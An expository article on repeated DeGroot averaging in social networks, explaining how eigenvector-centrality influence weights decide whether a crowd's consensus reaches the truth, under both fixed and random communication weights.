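# When repeated averaging with random influence weights reaches the truth: eigenvector centrality and the wisdom of crowds

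## Private signals, repeated averaging and the question of accuracy

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of a large group's pooled estimate to land closer to the truth than most of its members' separate estimates. Researchers in social learning study, among other things, whether that accuracy lasts when people hear each other's beliefs. In the simplest model, each member of a group (an agent) starts with one noisy private estimate of an unknown number, then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs they hear. When the weights are random, who listens to whom, and how closely, changes by chance from one round to the next. Under mild conditions, such a group eventually agrees. As the group grows, it reaches the truth exactly when the expected share of the final belief that comes from its most influential member shrinks to zero.

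### Why averages are accurate

Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported on a competition at a livestock show in the west of England. Competitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton obtained their cards, of which 787 were usable. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the working papers and found small errors in both figures. The median guess was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197, which was also the average of the 787 guesses. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so a typical individual guess was much less accurate than the average or the median.

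Averaging works because errors on either side of the truth cancel. To make that exact, write μ for the truth, a fixed unknown number, and p_i(0) for agent i's signal, the private estimate that the agent holds before anyone talks. Each signal is the truth plus noise, p_i(0) = μ + e_i. The noise has mean zero, so no signal leans systematically high or low, and the noise terms of different agents are independent. If every signal has variance σ², the variance of the plain average of n signals is

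(1/n²) · nσ² = σ²/n.

The factor 1/n² comes from dividing the sum by n, and the n variances add because the signals are independent. The typical error is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. For 787 signals with a standard deviation of 61.9 pounds, it is 61.9/√787, or about 2.2 pounds. The crowd's exact estimate of the ox's weight was therefore partly luck, but under these assumptions a miss of ten pounds would have been extremely unlikely. The calculation does not require a bell curve, which matters because Wallis found that Galton's guesses were skewed and fat-tailed.

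Now let one person count for more. Suppose a respected butcher's guess makes up a share w of the group's estimate however large the group is, and the other n − 1 agents split the rest equally. The variance becomes

w²σ² + (1 − w)²σ²/(n − 1).

The second term still vanishes as n grows, but the first stays constant. With w = 0.1, the typical error for 787 guessers roughly triples to 6.5 pounds, and with a million guessers it is still 6.2 pounds. This happens even if the butcher is an ordinary judge, because nothing cancels the butcher's error.

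### Averaging in rounds

People who talk to each other do not hand their guesses to a statistician. They hear a few of the others, adjust, and pass on the adjusted figure. DeGroot averaging is the simplest account of this. In round t, agent i puts weight X_t(i, j) on agent j's current belief. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights sum to one. Together they form the weight matrix X_t, a table with one row per listener and one column per speaker. The new beliefs are

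p(t) = X_t p(t−1),

which is shorthand for every agent taking their own weighted average at once. No fresh information enters after the start. Applying the rule t times gives p(t) = X_t X_{t−1} … X_1 p(0), so each belief remains, at every stage, a weighted average of the original signals.

Three competitors, Ann, Ben and Carol, guess 1,140, 1,260 and 1,200 pounds, so the plain average is 1,200. In the first round, Ann and Carol each overhear Ben and move halfway to his figure, while Ben hears nobody and keeps his own. In the second, Ben asks the other two for their current figures and gives all three equal weight, while Ann and Carol keep theirs.

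| Agent | Signal | Round 1 weights on Ann, Ben, Carol | Belief after round 1 | Round 2 weights on Ann, Ben, Carol | Belief after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1,140 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1,200 | 1, 0, 0 | 1,200 |
| Ben | 1,260 | 0, 1, 0 | 1,260 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1,230 |
| Carol | 1,200 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1,230 | 0, 0, 1 | 1,230 |

Ben's second-round average gives too much weight to his own signal, although it looks fair, because half of Ann's figure and half of Carol's already came from him. Multiplying the two matrices shows that his 1,230 is made up of one sixth of Ann's signal, one sixth of Carol's and two thirds of his own. If Ben had kept track of the first round, he could have undone the mixing. Ann's 1,200 is the midpoint between his 1,260 and her original 1,140, and Carol's 1,230 is the midpoint between his 1,260 and her original 1,200, so the fair average of the three original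 signals is 1,200.

The order of the conversations also matters, even when the conversations and weights are the same. If Ben consults the others first and they overhear Ben afterwards, Ben settles on 1,200. Ben's signal then makes up two ninths of the three final beliefs combined, compared with five ninths in the original order.

An early version of the averaging rule appeared in 1956, when the social psychologist John French modeled opinions as points on a scale and influence as a force that grows with the distance between two opinions. Each person moves to the point where the forces balance, which in the simplest case is the mean of their own opinion and those of the people who influence them. The mathematician Frank Harary, in a chapter of Cartwright's *Studies in Social Power* (1959), showed that French's process has the same mathematics as a Markov chain, a random process in which each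 step depends only on the one before. He also showed that if influence can travel from anyone to anyone else, the final common opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones. Friedkin and Johnsen (1997) trace the rule's development from this work to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who stated it in general form in 1974.

This early work was mostly about agreement. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, examined the flaw in the agents' reasoning. They called Ben's mistake persuasion bias, which is the failure to account for possible repetition in the information one receives. Because of this bias, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

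Economists call the rule naive because of persuasion bias. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) explains how close the rule comes to being right. Averaging is correct in the first round if the signals are independent and normally distributed, because Bayesian updating then weights each signal by its precision (one divided by its variance). The error begins in the second round, when agents apply the same weights to beliefs that now partly depend on the same signals.

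Repeated averaging is useful because an agent who can hear only five neighbours learns about everyone else's signals by listening to those five again after they have listened to others. Correcting for the repetition requires knowing who spoke to whom and when. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) describes agents who know too little about the wider network to trace the path that information took. Ben could have corrected for it only because his group had three members, and people struggle even at that size. Golub and Jackson cite experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv in which subjects in three-person networks updated fairly well in some circumstances, but less well with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin. *A Model of Persuasion* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2000) offers another interpretation, that agents act as though the people they happen to listen to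 were a representative sample of everyone with valuable information.

The rule is still mechanical, and in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) distinguish it for that reason from models whose agents reason about what others know. In the cascade models they survey, people choose one after another and see only earlier choices. A few early choices can then outweigh the private signals of everyone who follows, even though everyone reasons perfectly. DeGroot agents reason less well, but they share more information because they tell each other their actual beliefs.

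### Why the weights change

DeGroot's agents use the same weights in every round. Huang, Heidergott and Lindner (2019), in *Naïve learning in social networks with random communication*, object that this misreads the data behind the weights. A researcher who counts how often two people talk over a year, or asks people how much they value each other's opinions, gets an average. But people meet colleagues by chance, hold meetings on different days and hear experts one at a time, and as Ben's case shows, the order of these conversations can decide whose signal counts. *Gaussian Learning-Without-Recall in a Dynamic Social Network* (2016) applies similar reasoning to stable friendships, letting agents hear a changing subset of a fixed circle on the ground that our contacts do not all speak to us at once.

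Sometimes people's contacts change. Mudekereza (2025), in *Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks*, gives the example of Moving to Opportunity, a mid-1990s experiment that offered randomly chosen low-income families housing vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Families who moved had to find new contacts. *Information Flows in a Dynamic Network* (2017) models agents who form links at random, weigh their contacts by reliability and can lose their place in the network if their opinions are inaccurate. That last feature falls outside the basic model, which assumes that the weights are independent of the signals, so chance meetings do not favour people who guessed well.

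Each X_t becomes a random matrix whose probability distribution stays the same from round to round. Successive draws may be independent or correlated, as when two people who met yesterday are unlikely to meet again today. Fixed weights are the special case in which only one matrix is possible. With random weights, the final belief depends on both the noise in the signals and the random sequence of conversations. Because that sequence is random, so is the share of each agent's signal in the final belief.

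### What counts as reaching the truth

Some noise always survives in a finite group, so no one group can be expected to be exactly right. Naive agents can't be expected to make the best possible use of their signals either. As Golub and Jackson note, DeMarzo and colleagues had already shown that the consensus in a group of fixed size is optimal only if the weights satisfy a knife-edge condition. In a large group, however, agents can waste a good deal of information and still come arbitrarily close to the truth, provided that there is enough of it.

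The theory therefore takes two limits in sequence. The first holds the group size n fixed and lets the number of rounds go to infinity, so that each agent's belief settles at a long-run value, p_i(∞). If these values are all equal, their common value is the consensus. The second limit compares these long-run beliefs across groups as n grows.

Whether the crowd reaches the truth can depend on which goes to infinity first, the number of agents or the number of rounds. Suppose n agents sit in a circle, and each gives a third of the weight to their own belief and a third to each of their two neighbours' beliefs. After t rounds a belief combines at most 2t + 1 signals, so its variance is at least σ²/(2t + 1), however large the circle is. After ten rounds, for example, signals from more than ten places away have not arrived, so each belief combines at most 21 signals, and with guesses as scattered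 as Galton's the typical error is still at least 13 pounds. If the number of rounds goes to infinity first, every signal ends up with a share of 1/n and the variance becomes σ²/n, which goes to zero as n grows. In *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect*, Bullo, Fagnani and Franci (2019) found that preserving a crowd's wisdom over finitely many rounds is strictly distinct from preserving it in the long run, so a theorem about the long run does not guarantee accuracy after only a few rounds.

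Golub and Jackson call a growing sequence of groups wise if the long-run beliefs converge in probability to the truth. That is, for every margin ε > 0,

P( max_i |p_i(∞) − μ| ≥ ε ) → 0 as n → ∞.

A sequence of groups is wise if the chance that at least one agent ends up a pound or more from the truth falls towards zero as the groups grow, and if the same holds for an ounce or any other margin. Mudekereza extends this definition to random weights and calls it collective intelligence. The probability then covers the draw of the weights as well as the signals.

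All signals must also lie within a fixed range, and their variances must never fall below some positive minimum. This minimum rules out cases where a group reaches the truth because one member knew it almost perfectly from the start. Signals can otherwise differ in quality.

Two extreme cases from Golub and Jackson show that a group can agree without being wise. If every agent puts equal weight on everyone, the group agrees after one round on the average of all the signals, and it is wise by the law of large numbers. If every agent listens only to one particular agent, the group agrees just as quickly on that agent's signal, and adding more agents does not bring it closer to the truth.

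## Influence and eigenvector centrality when the weights are fixed

Most groups fall between these two extremes. People listen to several others, and some people have many more listeners than the rest. Each signal's share of the consensus is easiest to calculate when the weights are the same in every round. If T is this fixed weight matrix, then p(t) = Tᵗp(0).

### The influence equation

Suppose that the group eventually agrees, whatever signals it starts from. The consensus is a weighted average of the signals,

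s_1 p_1(0) + s_2 p_2(0) + … + s_n p_n(0),

where s_i, agent i's influence weight, is the share of i's signal in the consensus. The shares sum to one.

Golub and Jackson find them by moving the starting point. Let the agents talk for one round, then treat their new beliefs, Tp(0), as if they were the original signals. The rest of the conversation is unchanged, so it has to end at the same consensus. With s as a row vector, this means that s p(0) = sT p(0). Because the equality holds for every possible set of signals,

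s = sT.

For a single agent, the equation reads

s_i = Σ_j s_j T(j, i).

Agent i's influence is the sum, over everyone who listens to i, of the listener's influence multiplied by the weight the listener puts on i. Influential people are therefore the ones other influential people listen to. Multiplying s by the weight matrix leaves it unchanged, so s is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and its entries are the agents' eigenvector centralities. Edmund Landau applied the idea to chess tournaments in 1895, and Google's PageRank uses a slightly adjusted version to rank web pages, with links in place of attention.

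In Golub and Jackson's three-agent example, Ann splits her weight equally between Ben and Carol, Ben copies Ann, and Carol copies Ben.

| Agent | Weights on Ann, Ben, Carol | Total weight received | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Ben | 1, 0, 0 | 3/2 | 2/5 |
| Carol | 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/5 |

Only Ben listens to Ann, and he gives her all his weight, so s_Ann = s_Ben. Only Ann listens to Carol, with weight one half, so s_Carol = ½ s_Ann. The influences of Ann, Ben and Carol are therefore in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, and dividing by five so that they sum to one gives 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. These values also satisfy Ben's equation, because half of Ann's 2/5 plus all of Carol's 1/5 is 2/5.

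Ben receives 1.5 times as much weight as Ann, but they have equal influence because most of the weight he receives comes from Carol, who has little influence.

If Ann, Ben and Carol start with beliefs of 1,140, 1,260 and 1,300 pounds, the consensus is 1,220, compared with a plain average of 1,233. After five rounds they hold 1,205, 1,240 and 1,210. Weighting those three figures by 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 gives 1,220 again. This influence-weighted average is the same after every round, even as the individual beliefs change, because s p(t) = sT p(t−1) = s p(t−1).

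Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, explain the same vector through a random walk. To trace the sources of Ann's belief, the walk starts at Ann and steps to Ben or Carol with probability one half each. It keeps stepping from listener to speaker, with the weights as probabilities. The probability that the walk is at Carol after t steps equals the share of Carol's signal in Ann's belief after t rounds. Over a long walk, s_i is the fraction of time spent at agent i.

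Control engineers often call an agent's share of the group's final estimate its social power. Under the averaging rule used here, social power equals eigenvector centrality. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (Tian, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two because its agents can keep giving weight to their initial estimates in every round. An agent's share then also depends on how readily each agent yields to the others.

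### When beliefs settle

The equation s = sT can have a solution even when beliefs never settle. In Golub and Jackson's simplest example, two agents each ignore their own belief and copy the other's. If they start at 1,140 and 1,260, they swap figures every round forever. The vector (1/2, 1/2) solves the equation and implies a consensus of 1,200, but neither agent ever holds that belief.

Such cases cannot occur if the network is strongly connected and aperiodic. It is strongly connected if influence can travel, directly or through others, from any agent to any other. It is aperiodic if no whole number greater than one divides the length of every cycle of listening. The two swapping agents fail the second condition because their only cycle has length two. Ann's group has one cycle of length two, from Ann to Ben and back, and one of length three, through Carol and Ben, so its beliefs settle.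 If Carol copied Ann instead of Ben, every cycle would have even length and the beliefs would oscillate. In a strongly connected network, one agent who gives some weight to their own belief is enough to prevent oscillation, because that agent forms a cycle of length one.

Under these conditions, after enough rounds every belief contains a positive share of every signal. Ann's group needs five rounds, and the smallest share is then one eighth. The highest belief after five rounds therefore contains at least a one-eighth share of the lowest starting belief, and the lowest contains at least a one-eighth share of the highest starting belief, so the gap between highest and lowest shrinks by at least a quarter. The same happens in every later block of five rounds, so the gap goes to zero.

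A group that is not strongly connected may contain several closed circles, whose members listen only to each other. Golub and Jackson show that, if beliefs do not cycle, each closed circle reaches its own consensus and everyone else ends up with a mixture of those consensus beliefs. Agents outside the closed circles have no influence on the final beliefs.

### Degree and self-confidence

An agent's degree is the number of people with whom the agent has ties. Degree is much easier to observe than eigenvector centrality, and in one important case it gives the same answer. Suppose that all ties are mutual and that everyone divides their weight equally among their neighbours. Then, as DeMarzo and colleagues pointed out,

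s_i = d_i / (d_1 + … + d_n),

where d_i is agent i's degree. To check the formula, write D for the sum of all degrees. A neighbour j has influence d_j/D and gives agent i a weight of 1/d_j, so j contributes 1/D to i's influence, whatever j's degree. Agent i has d_i neighbours and therefore receives d_i/D. A popular neighbour has more influence to pass on, but splits it among more people, and the two effects cancel exactly. In Ann's group the ties are not all mutual, so they don't.

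An agent's influence also depends on how much weight they give their own belief. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) lets agent i keep a share z_i of their own belief in each round and divide the remaining 1 − z_i as before. Influence is then proportional to s_i/(1 − z_i). If Carol keeps half of her own belief and gives Ben the other half, her influence doubles relative to the others', and each of the three agents has exactly one third of the total influence.

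Carol's stubbornness improves the group's estimate. If the signals have equal variance σ², the variance of the consensus falls from 0.36σ² to 0.33σ², the lowest possible for a weighted average of three such signals. But if she ignored the others completely, everyone would converge on her signal and the variance would be σ².

Como and colleagues then let each agent choose their self-confidence to make their final estimate as precise as possible. As long as no one becomes completely stubborn, every equilibrium gives all agents the best estimate they could have obtained by pooling their signals directly. Agents acting in their own interest can therefore correct for a lopsided network, although each agent's best choice depends on everyone else's self-confidence.

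### The largest influence weight decides

Golub and Jackson's main theorem concerns a growing sequence of groups, each of which has a matrix T that satisfies the two conditions above. The sequence is wise if and only if

max_i s_i → 0 as n → ∞.

The proof starts from the variance of the consensus. The signals are independent and unbiased, so the consensus has mean μ and variance Σ s_i²σ_i², where σ_i² is the variance of agent i's signal. Write H for Σ s_i², the concentration of influence. It equals 1/n when all agents count equally and 1 when one agent decides everything. It also satisfies

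(max_i s_i)² ≤ H ≤ max_i s_i.

The first inequality holds because H includes the square of the largest weight. The second holds because replacing one factor in each square with the largest weight cannot decrease the sum, and the new sum equals max_i s_i because the weights sum to one.

If the largest weight goes to zero, so does H. The variance of the consensus then goes to zero too, because signals within a fixed range have bounded variances. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the consensus misses the truth by ε or more is at most this variance divided by ε², so it also goes to zero for every ε > 0.

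Now suppose that the largest weight stays above some c > 0 in infinitely many of the groups. If every signal has a variance of at least v, the consensus in those groups has a variance of at least c²v. This alone does not rule out wisdom, because a large variance could come from enormous errors that almost never happen. But if all signals lie in a range of width R, no error can exceed R, so

variance ≤ ε² + R² · P(|consensus − μ| ≥ ε).

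If ε = c√v/2, the error is at least ε with probability at least 3c²v/(4R²). This bound does not depend on n, so the probability does not fall to zero as the group grows.

The theorem allows influence to be far from equal. If nobody in a crowd like Galton's had more than a thousandth of the influence, H would be at most 1/1,000 and the typical error at most 2 pounds, however unevenly people shared influence below that limit. Equal influence is still best for a group of fixed size whose signals are equally reliable. Mossel and Tamuz show that this also holds for yes-or-no questions. If agents start from independent, equally reliable guesses and round the consensus to yes or no, they are right most often when their influence is equal.

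When ties are mutual and have equal weights, the theorem implies that the group is wise if and only if the largest degree, as a fraction of the sum of all degrees, tends to zero as the group grows. One person can therefore have a thousand friends without making the group unwise, provided the network has enough other friendships.

The outcome can depend on how much weight people give to popular neighbours. In *Degree-Weighted DeGroot Learning*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2023) let agents weight each neighbour j in proportion to d_j^α, where d_j is j's degree. Agents weight neighbours equally when α = 0, favour popular ones when α is positive, and discount them when α is negative. An agent i's influence is then proportional to d_i^α times the sum of d_j^α over i's neighbours.

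In one of their examples, a hub has ties to everyone else, and each of the others has on average one further contact. Under equal weighting, the hub's influence tends to one third. With α = −1 it tends to zero, so the group becomes wise even though the network is unchanged. In another example, the hub has only about √n contacts, and its influence tends to zero under equal weighting. If agents weight neighbours by the square of their degree, it tends to one half.

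### The star and the line

Golub and Jackson's unbalanced star has a leader and n − 1 followers. Each follower puts weight 1 − ε on the leader and ε on their own belief. The leader keeps weight 1 − δ for their own belief and divides δ equally among the followers. If the leader's influence is s_1, the followers have 1 − s_1 between them, and the influence equation becomes

s_1 = (1 − δ)s_1 + (1 − ε)(1 − s_1), so s_1 = (1 − ε)/(1 − ε + δ).

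With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the leader's influence is 0.83 regardless of how many followers there are. If the signals are as scattered as the guesses Galton collected, the typical error is about 52 pounds whether there are a hundred followers or a million.

The leader can have a lot of influence even if each follower gives it little weight, because the leader's influence depends on the ratio of 1 − ε to δ. If every follower gives the leader 1 percent and the leader gives the followers 1 percent in total, the leader's influence is one half. If each follower gives the leader only 1/n while δ stays at 0.1, the leader's influence falls to about 1.3 percent in a group of 787 and approaches zero as the group grows, even though every follower listens to the leader and to no other follower.

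In the unbalanced line, no agent has such an audience. The agents stand in a row, and each puts weight 1 − δ on the neighbour in front and δ on the neighbour behind. The agent at the front puts the 1 − δ on itself, and the agent at the back puts the δ on itself. With δ = 1/4, the first agent receives 3/4 from itself, 3/4 from the second agent and nothing from anyone further back. Its total is 1.5, compared with 1 for an agent in the middle.

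The first agent's equation is s_1 = ¾s_1 + ¾s_2, so s_2 is a third of s_1. Each later agent likewise has a third of the influence of the one before. In a long line, the influences approach 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, so the first agent supplies about two thirds of the consensus. Each agent's average favours the front of the line, and repeated averaging compounds this along the whole line. Counting an agent's direct listeners, or even the listeners' listeners, would not reveal this effect.

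### Prominent groups, balance and dispersion

The theorem is about influence weights, which depend on the whole matrix. Golub and Jackson also looked for network features that show whether anyone will keep too much influence.

One such feature is a prominent group, a set of agents whose signals enter everyone else's beliefs within some number of rounds. Suppose that after t rounds these signals make up at least a share α of every outsider's belief. Applying the influence equation to Tᵗ, which has the same s, gives a lower bound on the group's combined influence s_B:

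s_B ≥ α(1 − s_B), so s_B ≥ α/(1 + α).

If ten commentators supply a tenth of every outsider's belief, they together have at least 1/11 of the influence, so at least one of them has 1/110 or more, however large the audience. Wisdom therefore fails if the groups in the sequence always contain a prominent set whose size stays bounded and whose α stays above some positive constant. The actual influence can be much larger than this lower bound. For the star's leader, α is 0.5 after one round, so the bound is one third, but the actual influence is 0.83.

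In a three-page summary of their work, Golub and Jackson also state the converse, that a society without such a set is wise. This holds because an agent who keeps a share c of the consensus in every group must eventually supply nearly that share of everyone's belief. That can take many rounds. In the line, the first agent's signal needs n − 1 rounds just to reach the last agent, so checking for prominence there amounts to calculating the long-run influences.

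Their two other conditions apply directly to the weights in T:

- Balance: the weight that a small group receives from outsiders is at most a fixed multiple C of the weight that it gives to outsiders. This must hold for all groups up to a size limit that grows without bound as n grows, although the limit may grow very slowly.
- Minimal out-dispersion: there is a number q such that every group of bounded size with at least q members puts more than some fixed weight r > 0 on any set that contains almost everyone, once n is large.

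Together, these conditions guarantee wisdom. To see why, number the agents from most to least influential and split them into the top k and the rest. Adding up the influence equation over the top k and cancelling the weight they give each other leaves

Σ_{i ≤ k} s_i · (weight i puts on the rest) = Σ_{j > k} s_j · (weight j puts on the top k).

In large groups, we can choose k to be at least q, within the size limit in the balance condition and small compared with n, such that k·s_k is close to zero. Otherwise, i·s_i would stay above some x > 0 throughout a growing range, and the influences would sum to at least x(1/q + 1/(q+1) + …), which eventually exceeds one. By out-dispersion, the left side of the equation is at least r·s_q. By balance, the rest put a total weight of at most Ck on the top k, so the right side is at most Ck·s_k. So s_q goes to zero, and at most q − 1 agents can keep any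 influence in the limit.

Balance then rules out those few as well. If agent k were the last to keep some influence as n grew, the ratio s_k/s_{k+1} would grow without bound. But the same equation, applied at that k, limits this ratio to at most C.

Balance alone is not enough, because it rules out only sudden drops in influence. The line is balanced with C = 3, since for every weight of 1/4 that crosses a boundary in one direction, 3/4 crosses in the other. Influence on the line falls by a factor of three from each agent to the next, which balance allows. The line fails out-dispersion, because the first q agents listen only to one another and to agent q + 1.

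Golub and Jackson construct a network with out-dispersion but no balance by treating two rounds of updating on the star as one. The new matrix is T², so the leader's influence remains 0.83 for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. Each follower now gives 5 percent of their weight to the followers as a group through the leader, which is enough for out-dispersion. But the leader receives 0.7 from every follower and gives them only 0.14 in total, so balance fails by a wider margin with each new follower.

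The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Golub and Jackson acknowledge that they can be hard to check for a given sequence of networks.

### Accuracy after a few rounds

Real conversations stop after a limited number of rounds, often before the group has agreed. Bullo and colleagues therefore ask whether the average of everyone's beliefs is accurate at a given time. They define four properties, with all limits in probability as n grows:

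| Property | What must approach the truth |
|---|---|
| One-time wise | The average belief after one round |
| Finite-time wise | The average belief after k rounds, for every fixed k |
| Wise | The average belief in the long run |
| Uniformly wise | The average belief in all rounds at once, so that even its largest error goes to zero |

Requiring the average belief to be accurate is weaker than requiring every belief to be accurate. In the circle where agents listen to their two neighbours, individual beliefs are still inaccurate after ten rounds, but their average always equals the plain average of the signals.

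Agent j's share of the average belief after k rounds is the average of column j of Tᵏ. The group is finite-time wise if and only if, for every fixed k, the largest of these column averages goes to zero. The proof is the same as for the long run, with column averages in place of influence weights.

A group can fail this test and still be accurate in the long run. Bullo and colleagues join a star to a tightly knit circle. For example, in a group of 200, a hub is tied to 99 followers who have no other ties, and the other 100 people are all tied to one another. One of those 100 is also tied to the hub. Everyone weights their neighbours equally, so influence is proportional to degree, and the hub's influence is 1/101.

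After one round, however, all 99 followers have replaced their own beliefs with the hub's signal, which now makes up almost half of the average. With Galton's spread of guesses, the typical error of the average jumps from 4.4 pounds to 31. In the long run it falls back to about 6 pounds, because the 100 people in the circle have nearly all the ties and hence nearly all the influence. The recovery is slow because the two halves share a single tie, which a random walker on the hub's side takes about 200 steps on average to cross. As groups of this kind grow, the long-run error vanishes, but the error after one round stays at about half of one person's typical error.

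The line fails in the opposite way. After k rounds, the first agent's signal has reached at most k + 1 people, so its share of the average is at most (k + 1)/n. Every other signal has reached at most 2k + 1 people, so its share is at most (2k + 1)/n. The average is therefore accurate after any fixed number of rounds in a large enough group, even though the first agent's signal eventually has two thirds of the weight in the consensus. Bullo and colleagues simulated a similar line of 100 agents. The average stayed close to the truth for a time proportional to the size of the group, then drifted away and stayed wrong.

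Even a group that is both finite-time wise and wise can be badly wrong at intermediate times. In another of their networks, a hierarchy, each superior has two subordinates, and everyone but the top agent copies their immediate superior. The top agent gives equal weight to their own belief and to that of each agent in the bottom layer. With 15 layers there are 32,767 agents, and the top agent's long-run influence is about 1/15. But after exactly 14 rounds, every agent in the bottom layer, which makes up just over half of the group, holds the top agent's original signal. Adding layers lowers the top agent's long-run influence and delays the round when this happens, but does not prevent it.

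Mutual ties with equal weights prevent both the line's late drift and the hierarchy's bad round. For such networks, Bullo and colleagues prove that if no signal's share of the average belief exceeds m after the first round, no signal's share exceeds 2√m after any later round. A network that is accurate after one round therefore stays accurate after any number of rounds, and also in the long run if it is connected and aperiodic. The first round is inaccurate only if someone has ties to a fraction of the group that does not shrink to zero as the group grows, and those neighbours have few other ties, as the hub's followers do.

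## When agents with random weights agree, and how fast

A researcher who knows a fixed weight matrix can calculate everyone's influence before the conversation starts. When the weights are random, two identical groups with identical signals can settle on different beliefs. A group may also never agree, even if repeating any one of the weight matrices it uses would bring everyone to a consensus.

### How each signal's share settles

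After t rounds the beliefs are

p(t) = X_t ⋯ X_2 X_1 p(0).

Each new matrix goes on the left because agents apply their new weights to their current beliefs, which already reflect every earlier round. Row i of the product lists the share of each signal in agent i's belief, and column j lists the share of agent j's signal in each agent's belief.

In the livestock-show example, Ann and Carol first moved halfway to Ben's figure, and Ben then averaged all three. Ben's column changed as follows.

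| Share of Ben's signal in | Ann's belief | Ben's belief | Carol's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| After round 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Each entry is a weighted average of the entries in the line above, so the largest entry cannot rise and the smallest cannot fall. After two rounds, all three shares lie between 1/2 and 2/3. If the group eventually agrees, Ben's influence will be in that range, no matter who listens to whom in later rounds.

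If the gap between the largest and smallest entries in each column shrinks to zero, every entry in column j approaches the same number, π_j. Every row of the product then approaches the vector π = (π_1, …, π_n), and every agent approaches the consensus π_1 p_1(0) + … + π_n p_n(0). The π_j are influence weights, like s_1, …, s_n in the fixed-weight case, but they vary with the sequence of conversations.

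Huang and colleagues point out that the usual treatment of Markov chains multiplies new matrices on the right. A random walker takes one step according to X_1, the next according to X_2 and so on, which gives the product X_1 X_2 ⋯ X_t. The rows of this product also tend to become alike, but the common row usually keeps changing because the walker's position depends most on the latest steps. A walk that traces a belief back to its source takes the rounds in reverse, which gives X_t ⋯ X_2 X_1. This walk ends with the same early rounds however long the conversation lasts, so the shares can settle. With fixed weights, the order makes no difference because both products are Tᵗ.

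### Adding a round at the start

Suppose that the group skips the first round and starts with X_2. Let π' be the influence vector of this shorter process. The rows of X_t ⋯ X_2 approach π', and multiplying that product on the right by X_1 gives the full one, so

π = π'X_1.

For a single agent, the equation reads

π_i = Σ_j π'_j X_1(j, i).

The only difference from the equation for fixed weights is that the listeners' influence, π'_j, is measured from the second round on. If the weights are fixed, π' and π are the same vector and the equation becomes s = sT. With random weights, π' and π usually differ, but they have the same probability distribution if starting a round later makes no statistical difference. If the rounds are independent, π' is independent of X_1.

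We can use the equation to solve a simple case. In each round, a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben listens, and the listener moves halfway to the other's belief. If Ben listens in the first round, Ann's influence is ½ + ½π'_Ann. If Ann listens, it is ½π'_Ann. In binary, the first digit of Ann's influence after the point is therefore 1 if Ben listened in the first round and 0 if Ann did. The second round sets the second digit in the same way, and so on. Her influence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first round decides whether it is above or below one half. If we multiplied each new round's matrix on the right instead, its digit would go at the front, and the number would not converge.

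If the listener moves two thirds of the way instead, the same reasoning works in base three, with the digits 0 and 2. Ann's influence then can't lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and its possible values form the Cantor set, which has total length zero. In 1939, Paul Erdős studied the shape of the distribution when the listener moves less than halfway. Mudekereza uses this pair to show that the exact distribution of influence is hard to find even for two agents.

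Because the range of beliefs can only shrink, Huang and colleagues conclude that the first few rounds largely determine the consensus. They compare this to anchoring bias, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting figure. The agents receive no new information that could correct the effect of the early rounds. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) also lets agents change how they combine others' beliefs, though on a predetermined schedule and with fixed contacts. These agents receive a new signal in every round, and under suitable conditions they all become certain of the truth, even after an unlucky start.

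Sometimes the sequence of conversations has no effect on influence, even without new signals. If the same vector s satisfies s = sX_t in every round, the weighted average s p(t) never changes, so π = s whenever the group agrees. Everyone has equal influence if every matrix is doubly stochastic, meaning its columns as well as its rows sum to one, so each agent receives as much weight as they give. In Mudekereza's example, two neighbours sometimes run into each other. When they meet, each gives weight ε to the other's belief, and otherwise each keeps their own. If they keep meeting, each contributes half of the consensus, however small ε is and however irregular the meetings are.

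### A condition for agreement

Mudekereza's consensus theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The matrices are stationary: any run of rounds has the same joint distribution, whenever it starts.
- They are ergodic: over a long conversation, the frequency of any event approaches its probability. Anything that has a positive chance of happening in a stretch of rounds will therefore happen again and again.
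- There is a positive chance that some finite product X_t ⋯ X_1 has no zero entry. In other words, the agents can reach a point at which every belief contains part of every signal.

The weights may be correlated across rounds and between agents in the same round. Under these assumptions, beliefs converge with probability one to a consensus whose influence weights form the random vector π.

The argument for fixed weights relied on every block of a certain number of rounds shrinking the gap between the highest and lowest beliefs by at least a fixed fraction. With random weights, a block has only a positive chance of doing this, but ergodicity guarantees that such blocks keep occurring, and no round in between can widen the gap.

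Agreement alone requires less. If every agent's new belief includes at least a share δ of one particular agent's belief, the gap shrinks by at least a fraction δ, so agents reach agreement if a product can have one column without zeros. In one of Mudekereza's examples, Ben never listens to Ann, while Ann keeps a random share of her own belief in each round and takes the rest from Ben. Every product has a zero because Ben's belief never contains any of Ann's signal, but Ann's belief converges to Ben's signal, so they agree.

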